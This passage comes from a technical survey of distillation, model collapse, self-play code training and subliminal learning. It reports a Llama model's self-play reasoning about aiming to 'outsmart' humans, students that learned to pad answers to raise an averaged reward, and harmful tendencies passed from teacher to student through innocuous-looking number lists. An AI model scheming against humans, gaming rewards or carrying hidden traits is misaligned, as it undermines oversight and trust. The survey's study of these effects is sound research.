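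The teacher's wording can also be improbable for the student. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the training loss, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. If the teacher phrases its reasoning in an unfamiliar way, much of the training may go into learning the phrasing.

Finally, a small student may have too few parameters to reproduce everything the teacher does. It then learns a compromise, which can be worse than a good copy of a simpler teacher. Smaller steps would help with the multiplication, and rewording would help with the unfamiliar style, but the remedy for too few parameters is a larger student or a simpler teacher.

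### Larger teachers and longer reasoning

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) compared 20 models as teachers by training five small base models on each one's answers to the same 100,000 instructions. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version. In a separate test with one student, training on GPT-4's answers gave an average score of 5.7, compared with 16.2 for Qwen2.5 72B's answers. The scores measure how often a GPT model preferred the student's response to a reference response, so they partly reflect the judge's preferences. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge penalized the short answers that students learned to give from GPT-4.

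Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, used mathematics problems with definite answers instead. They trained ten students on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. One comparison was between long solutions, full of second thoughts and changes of approach, and short ones, both from 32-billion-parameter teachers. The other was between a large and a small teacher. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five tests:

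| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to three billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger students did better with long ones. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size mattered less for small students, and some of those differences are tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and two of those problems account for over 40% of the 3B student's gap between long and short solutions.

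The training data included only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, so wrong answers can't explain these results. Length probably explains part of them. After training on long solutions, the 3B student wrote 3,385 tokens per answer on average, against 576 after training on short ones, and it sometimes repeated itself without finishing. Training it on a mixture with one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, better than training on either kind alone. Knowledge of the subject also helped, since a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size.

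However, distillation lowered the scores of most of these students. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the Qwen experiments and included the students' scores before training, which the original comparison had left out. The original experiments therefore mainly show which teacher lowered scores less.

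Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were on average at least 30 points ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute every problem it had solved. Distillation now helped on most tasks. With the smallest students, a smaller teacher had an advantage over a large one on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked, but short reasoning had an advantage over long reasoning on only 2 of 10. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the counts are rough.

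Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's at every size, mainly because it solved more problems. On two such tasks, it solved 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its advantage largely disappeared when both teachers' data covered the same problems. In program records, the interpreter produces the outputs, so a stronger teacher can only add more rationales that reach those outputs.

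### Text that suits the student

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared more recent teachers. They had 11 reasoning models solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions, repeating every experiment three times. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and three of the students:

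| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 76.8 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 54.1 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 71.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 68.8 |

The smallest teacher gave better results than DeepSeek-R1 for the two smaller students and almost equal results for the largest. The students' limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Magistral and Phi-4 are about equally good at mathematics, but Magistral produced better results for all five students, by 8 to 15 points. The 14B student also learned much less from GPT-OSS than from the 4B Qwen teacher, so something about the teachers' text must matter too.

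To predict which solutions suit a student, Yang and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the student's probability for token $k$ of the solution, and $r_k$ is that token's rank among all the tokens the student could have written. Low values are better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, because the student would have written it anyway. One with a probability of 0.01 and rank 12 has a ratio of 2.6. One with a probability of 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of 0.9, because it is new to the student but close to what it might have written.

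Ranking teachers by this ratio closely matched ranking them by their students' scores, with an average correlation of 0.86. A developer can calculate the ratio without training a student, though the main evidence for it comes from mathematics.

### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied capacity under more controlled conditions. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities and were judged by their loss on new text. As the teacher improved, the student first improved and then got worse, a reversal known as the capacity gap.

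They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the number of parameters in the student and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants.

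The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer (the last bracket) and grows as the teacher gets better (the factors before it). If a better teacher lowers $L_T$ from 2.4 to 2.2 but raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the student's loss rises from 2.5 to 2.6.

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$. A small teacher trained for a very long time can therefore be too good for a student, just as a large one can. This could be why Lu and Liu's 8B teacher raised test scores less after training on 300 billion tokens than after 30 billion.

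The formula's error was about 1% or less. Busbridge and colleagues also observed students beating their teachers, which the formula can't describe because its penalty is always positive. The formula is about predicting web text, and learning from written rationales may follow a different rule.

Even a well-chosen teacher has limited value. With enough text or computing power, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only below a certain budget, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. That budget grows with the student's size.

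### Teaching the student on its own attempts

On-policy distillation, the second step in training the small Qwen3 models, looks like a natural remedy for unfamiliar text. The student writes the responses, and the teacher only assesses them. In a common version, each token gets the score

$$\log\frac{q}{\pi}$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $\pi$ the student's. If the student gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the score is -0.69, and training makes "7" less probable.

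The student has to write a token before the token can get a score, and this makes some lessons very slow. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, analyse a simplified model and show that one small update changes the probability of the token in proportion to

$$\left|\log\frac{q}{\pi}\right|\,\pi\,(1-\pi)^2$$

to within a factor of two. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.3, the expression equals 0.16. If the student gives it 0.001, the score is much higher but the expression is only 0.007, and the student writes the token 300 times less often. It may hardly ever learn what the teacher would have written.

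In a real model, an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. In one batch of 200 tokens, one end-of-response token accounted for 32% of these side effects, because the student had stopped where the teacher would almost certainly have continued. With further training, such a student can produce long, repetitive text while its probabilities still largely agree with the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues reduced these problems by using the ordinary distillation loss wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. That loss raises the probability of those tokens even if the student never writes them. This improved average accuracy over plain on-policy distillation by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in writing code.

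A high-scoring teacher may also have nothing new to teach the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used two teachers to train a 1.5B student that had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One teacher was a copy of the student improved by reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other was a 7B model trained on the same DeepSeek data as the student. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student learned nothing from it.

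In the next experiment, the improved 1.5B model was the student. Distillation from its own earlier version removed everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, and so did distillation from the 7B model, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers apparently had almost the same preferences about the student's text, so both moved the student back towards its earlier behaviour.

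*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer reversal. The strongest of its four teachers produced the worst 1.7B student, which scored about 2% on a mathematics competition. On average, this teacher gave the student's wrong solutions higher scores than the correct ones.

Developers often average the token scores in a response, which rewards padding. If a wrong solution of 100 tokens has a total score of -30, its average is -0.3. Adding 900 filler tokens that each score zero raises the average to -0.03, although the answer is still wrong. Wang and colleagues observed some student models that learned to pad their answers and others that stopped after a safe opening sentence. In both cases, the average score rose while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme scores prevented both problems.

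Another remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, as Qwen3's developers did. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried this with 200,000 responses and got a substantially better student than with on-policy distillation alone. The comparison student never saw those responses, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) instead adapts the teacher to the student, and reports consistent gains over ordinary distillation on four reasoning benchmarks.

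### Copying style and copying skill

A student model can sound like its teacher without matching its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that training open models on a commercial model's answers improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the difference. The paper concludes that developers of open models should improve the base model instead.

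Later results show that distillation can transfer more than style. Maimon and colleagues trained models on Qwen3-32B's explanations of real program runs, and the models became much better at predicting outputs. A confident tone can't produce such a gain, because the interpreter determines which answers are right. The explanations also include the intermediate steps, which a short answer leaves out.

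Style and skill are harder to separate in long reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues found that training on long reasoning mainly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but". These words often introduce a check of an earlier step, so copying them can help a student that can do the check, but may only lengthen the answers of one that can't.

The base model still matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave their students up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and the undistilled base model solved about as many problems as the distilled ones. In that experiment, distillation helped the student find solutions in fewer attempts but didn't noticeably extend what it could solve.

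### Text that the teacher has memorised

A teacher can also pass on parts of its own training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They gave it only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote both a question and an answer. Many of these closely matched real training examples. One output, a question about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, had the same explanation as the original but different wrong options. The two texts were only 70% similar when compared by characters, but 98.6% similar when compared by meaning. By a conservative estimate, matching characters would have missed nine-tenths of the memorised material.

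They then trained a smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 such examples. On most of eight benchmarks, it scored about as well as a model trained on the original data, but it scored 16 points lower on a test of following instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5, had filtered and processed the examples, so some of their quality may come from Gemini.

Barbero and colleagues argue that distillation is partly training on the teacher's original data. Their experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice. They used a prompt that draws out training examples, whereas a developer normally supplies the question. The method also requires control over the markers around a prompt, which users of closed models normally lack.

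In an execution pipeline, this risk is greatest where a strong model rewrites programs, as in CodeI/O. When asked to turn a messy file into a clean function, the model may write a standard solution it has memorised, perhaps from a benchmark. Running the program won't reveal this, because a memorised function also returns correct outputs. Developers who remove benchmark problems from their source files therefore need to check again after the rewriting. A search for shared runs of words can miss a problem that the model has reworded.

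### Checking answers and checking steps

When a strong model writes the rationales, as in CodeI/O, the student can learn to copy their style and length and to skip the same steps, even though the interpreter supplied the outputs.

Checking the final answer does little to solve these problems. Li, Yue and colleagues used only solutions that had passed such a check, and small student models still learned less from the long ones.

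Comparing the intermediate values with an execution trace catches false steps, but it misses steps that are true but too large, such as "47 × 38 = 1,786". A developer could look for these by checking the probability the student assigns to each correct value given the preceding text. If that probability is very low, the rationale has probably left something out.

Skipped steps are a particular risk when the model that writes the rationale can see the trace. *DOPD* (2026) describes a similar problem in on-policy distillation. When only the teacher received hints, the student improved slightly faster at first and then got worse. Yu, Li and colleagues argue that the student was imitating an advantage that the teacher got from the hints and that the student could not learn. They didn't test program traces, but a trace is a much stronger hint than the partial ones they used.

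A teacher's token scores can't replace either check, especially in long responses. The scores become less reliable as a response gets longer, while an interpreter's values are as reliable at step 10,000 as at step 10. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off a student's solutions at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000.

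The trace records only the correct run, however. If a student model writes that a variable holds 6 when it holds 7, the developer can find the mistake by comparing the answer with the trace, but the trace contains no example of how to notice and correct it. A teacher model can write that example, and the developer can then check the corrected values against the trace.

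## Repeated training on model-made data

A student can become the teacher of the next model. If each model trains on text from the one before, small losses can add up over many rounds, even when no single round does noticeable harm. Researchers call this model collapse.

### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, in place of a language model. The distribution has two parameters, a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round of training consists of drawing $n$ samples from the current distribution and fitting a new normal distribution to them.

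The standard way to fit the distribution, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. By this measure, samples are always at least as close to their own mean as to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too low on average. Each round multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/n$, and after $k$ rounds it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma^2$$

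where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance. With $n = 100$, about 37% remains after 100 rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$, 99% remains.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate right on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still falls to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If this factor were either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, one round of each would leave 75% of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs in which it grows large keep the average up. With $n = 100$, a typical run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds when dividing by $n-1$, and only 13% with maximum likelihood, which divides by $n$. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025)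 argues for judging collapse by single runs, because a developer of large models can't afford to train many and average them.

All these results assume that each fit uses only the newest $n$ samples and discards the older data. Later fits therefore cannot recover information that an earlier fit lost.

Among separate items, such as words or kinds of program, the rarest disappear first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so an item missing from the data gets a probability of zero and can't come back. By the paper's formula, an item that appears once in a large dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one and an 84% chance of being gone after ten rounds. The chance of being gone after ten rounds is 18% for an item that appears ten times and close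 to zero for one that appears 100 times.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse may be very slow when datasets are large. Real language models could collapse more slowly than the model they study, because they give some probability to things they have never seen, or faster, because they also make errors unrelated to sampling.

### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles, had it write the next 64, and trained the next model on its output. They repeated this for nine generations.

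Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in each round's training set, performance fell only slightly. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote confused sentences about architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

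The later models mostly produced text that was probable under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced. Part of the narrowing probably came from generating the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, and so favours common text in every round.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping old data when new model-made data is added. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. Loss on test stories rose from round to round when the next model trained only on the new stories, but stayed level or fell when it also trained on all the earlier ones.

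The second version also gives later models more data. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers replaced the old stories with the same amount of new generated text. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed starting set and didn't depend on humans having written it.

A simplified linear model shows the same pattern. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 rounds is 100 times the first round's error. If the data accumulate, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much as the first, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. If the datasets grow but are entirely generated, round $i$ adds $1/i$ as much, so the total is about 5.2 times the first round's error after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.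 *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a matching result for normal distributions. A developer who discards old data can still prevent the variance from collapsing, but only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

Accumulation didn't protect every kind of model equally. In experiments with an image generator trained on faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

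### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on deleting all earlier data, which developers don't do. They still consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

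*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The paper also shows that without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even when data accumulates.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the most complete answer for normal distributions. In its setting, each new batch mixes real and generated samples that nobody can tell apart, and all the old data are kept. If the process starts with 100 real samples, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every later sample is generated. If new data replace the old instead, the expected variance falls to 37% of the true value after 100 rounds.

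Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't mean that the model keeps learning. For the estimates to approach the true distribution, the sum

$$\sum_t r_t\,w_t$$

has to be infinite, where $r_t$ is the share of real samples in batch $t$ and $w_t$ is that batch's share of all the data so far. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is $0.01 \times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots)$, which grows without limit, so the estimates eventually become exact. If the real share itself shrinks as $1/t$, the sum stays finite and some error remains forever. "Eventually" can also be a very long time. Once more than half of each batch is generated, learning becomes slower as the generated share rises.

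*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is compatible with the other results if collapse means any loss compared with training on real data alone. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that models must keep getting worse once generated text enters their training data. But the proofs concern very simple models, and the experiments used small language models.

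### What a checker adds

The models in these experiments trained on whatever the previous model wrote. Developers usually filter synthetic data, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter has to be. Suppose each question has two possible answers and a model is wrong with probability $p$. A checker keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. The correct answers outnumber the wrong ones after filtering if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

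$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

In the paper's model, a student with unlimited data learns the right rule below this limit and the opposite rule above it. Without a filter, the limit is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 90%. A perfect checker keeps no wrong answers ($\psi = 0$), so the student learns the right rule as long as the generator is sometimes right.

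Feng and colleagues tested this by training a network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. The network got 20.2% of test problems right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

They then trained new networks on the first one's answers. Even with 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the first network had trained on, a new network was worse than the first. When a program discarded the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

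A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select among Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Using Llama 2 to select among its own summaries gave better results.

A biased checker passes its bias on to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for a linear model that repeated filtering pulls the model's estimates towards the checker's own. If the true value is 10 and the checker's estimate is 9, the model ends up at 9, and a stricter checker changes only how fast it gets there. The early rounds can still bring large gains. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, and after 40 rounds of filtered retraining its digits looked about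 as sharp as those from a generator trained on 60,000. Without the filter, its images deteriorated badly.

### Why an interpreter can't bring back missing programs

An interpreter has no such bias about outputs, so it can keep wrong ones out of the data for any number of rounds. In the eigenvalue experiment, the range of questions could not narrow because ordinary code drew the matrices at random. But if a model writes the questions, their range can narrow, and an interpreter can't prevent that.

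Suppose 1% of the programs a model writes are recursive, meaning they call themselves, and each new model trains only on 100 programs from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is recursive. If none is, the interpreter will still run them all and return correct outputs, so the results won't show that recursion is missing.

Filtering can even speed up the loss. Recursive programs are more likely to exceed a time or depth limit. If the filter removes half of them and a tenth of the other programs, the recursive share falls from 1% to 0.56% in one round and to about 0.05% after five, even without bad luck in sampling. Filters that score quality have a similar effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly selecting preferred outputs raises their average score while the variation in scores disappears.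 *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that selecting by quality often accelerates the loss of variance.

Some proofs that filtering works depend on a fixed list of questions. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that keeps a model's correct answers and sends the questions it failed to an outside source, which may be wrong most of the time. If that source gets 10% of them right, only about half a percent of the questions still lack a good answer after 50 rounds. The procedure works because failed questions stay on the list, whereas a model that invents its own programs has no list of the ones it didn't think of.

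### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system in which one model writes the programs and inputs and also solves the resulting tasks. It starts from a single function, which returns its input unchanged, and the model first writes a stock of further examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks from the stock and writes a program and an input that should differ from them. For program induction, it instead gets an earlier program and writes several new inputs and a short description.
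2. Python runs the program. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain risky modules or return different outputs on two runs, and adds the rest to the stock.
3. The model tries to solve output prediction, input prediction and program induction tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both its proposals and its solutions.

A solution earns 1 point if it is right. The reward for a proposed task depends on $s$, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed:

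$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is highest when success is rare, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task that the model solves once gets a reward of 0.875, and one it solves four times gets 0.5. Lucky guesses also count as successes. If a program returns one of eight values and the model can only guess which, the task gets 0.53 on average, slightly more than one the model solves half the time.

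The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 Coder. The last column is the gain in the average of the code and mathematics scores.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51.2 to 54.9 | 18.8 to 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7B | 56.6 to 61.6 | 23.9 to 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 14B | 60.0 to 63.6 | 20.2 to 43.0 | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more than smaller ones only in mathematics, which the self-made tasks didn't directly cover. The models may have had much of this ability already. The 14B model started behind the 7B model in mathematics, which suggests that its starting score understated what it could do. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scores 37.0 on the same tests without any self-play. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because the base models had already learned from a great deal of human code.

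Zhao and colleagues also tested whether showing the model its earlier tasks helps. Replacing those examples with a fixed prompt lowered the 7B general-purpose model's mathematics score from 38.4 to 33.1 and its code score from 55.2 to 54.4. The researchers suggest that the examples lead to more varied tasks. When the model still proposed tasks but was not trained to do so, the overall average fell less, from 46.8 to 45.4.

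Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, and some of its reasoning was worrying. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say such systems still need oversight. They report several cases but no rate, so it's unclear how common this was or whether self-play caused it. The reward depends on the format and the final answer, so training doesn't discourage such text if the answer is right.

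### Where self-play stalls

Later work has found self-play hard to sustain. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict program outputs in a similar loop, with and without the filter that admits only programs that run and return the same output twice. Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, but fell below 1% without it, even when the solver's reward depended on the interpreter's output. The unfiltered training data filled up with programs whose results depended on factors such as the random order of a set.

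In some runs, the solver's reward was the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with one another. With the filter, this reward worked almost as well as checking the answers. Without it, the attempts converged on the same wrong answers and earned nearly full reward. When the filter let through even 5% of the failed programs, the gap between reward and real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, although test scores held up until that share was much larger.

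In these runs, unlike in Absolute Zero, the proposer got full reward for tasks that the solver never solved, which could make collapse more likely. But Pu and colleagues also found a ceiling in the stable runs, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems. The filter kept the data correct but didn't improve that ability.

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways tasks can seem more varied than they are. A system may compare new tasks only with others in the same batch, which lets old tasks recur in later rounds. It may also compare tasks by their wording, and so treat tasks that require the same reasoning as different. Absolute Zero is vulnerable to a version of the first problem, because it shows the model only a few earlier tasks at a time.

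One remedy is to use outside material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, a successor in which the model bases its questions on passages from a collection of documents. The documents supply some of the variety that the model would otherwise have to invent.

### Pipelines that start from human code

Case2Code takes its programs from outside sources, and only the inputs come from a model. If a developer used each newly trained model to write inputs for the next round, the programs would stay the same, so a rare kind would be as common in round 50 as in round 1 unless badly chosen inputs caused the filters to drop it.

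*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this reasoning. It studies networks of models that train on one another's output, and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model it learns from draws only on stable sources. A fixed collection of human code is such a source, but the result concerns simpler statistical models.

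The inputs could still become less varied. If each model that writes inputs were trained on the previous model's inputs, small round numbers might become more common each time. A developer can detect this by measuring code coverage, because the branches that no input reaches are still in the code. Coverage can't reveal missing programs in the same way, because there is no code to measure.

CodeI/O's risk from repeated training falls between those of Case2Code and Absolute Zero. A model rewrote every program, so repeated rewriting could make the programs more alike, but the developers can always return to the original files. New collections of public code will include more programs written by models, so the older collections are worth keeping.

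## Hidden traits passed on through numbers and code

The inputs in a program record are often lists of numbers that a model chose. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences by training only on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. They called this subliminal learning.

### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers, and kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the system prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal. As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from a teacher model that had no favourite animal.

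The students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Nature*. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher tended to give harmful answers, and its student did too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. In their summary of the evidence in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues note that rationales can also carry traits.

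Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

### A theorem about one small step

They also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training on a teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move a student with the same starting parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher.

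A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows why. Suppose it outputs the number $u + v$, $u$ is the strength of its preference for owls, and both parameters start at 0. Raising $u$ to 0.1 produces a teacher that outputs 0.1. A student that also starts with both parameters at 0 is then trained only to match this number. Gradient descent raises $u$ and $v$ equally, to 0.05 each, so the student's preference for owls rises even though its training data had nothing to do with owls. If the student instead output $v - u$, training it to match 0.1 would lower $u$ to -0.05, and its preference for owls would fall.

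The general argument is short. Let $d$ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $Jd$. If the student reduces its squared error by one small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The dot product of this change with $d$ is

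$$d \cdot \eta J^{\top}J d = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher got its trait from one small step of gradient descent, the student's step also strengthens the trait, or at least doesn't weaken it. The prompts can be about anything.

The argument applies only if the student and teacher start with identical parameters, the steps are small, and the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs. It doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. Experiments also go well beyond these conditions. Students take many steps on filtered samples, and some teachers get their trait from a system prompt, which doesn't change their parameters.

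### When the effect appears

Replications have confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) used open models because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the original ones. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, though generally less strongly than training on numbers.

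Results for the same model can conflict. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) report that some Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

Much of the dispute concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the changes can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters, so they called the transfer an artifact.

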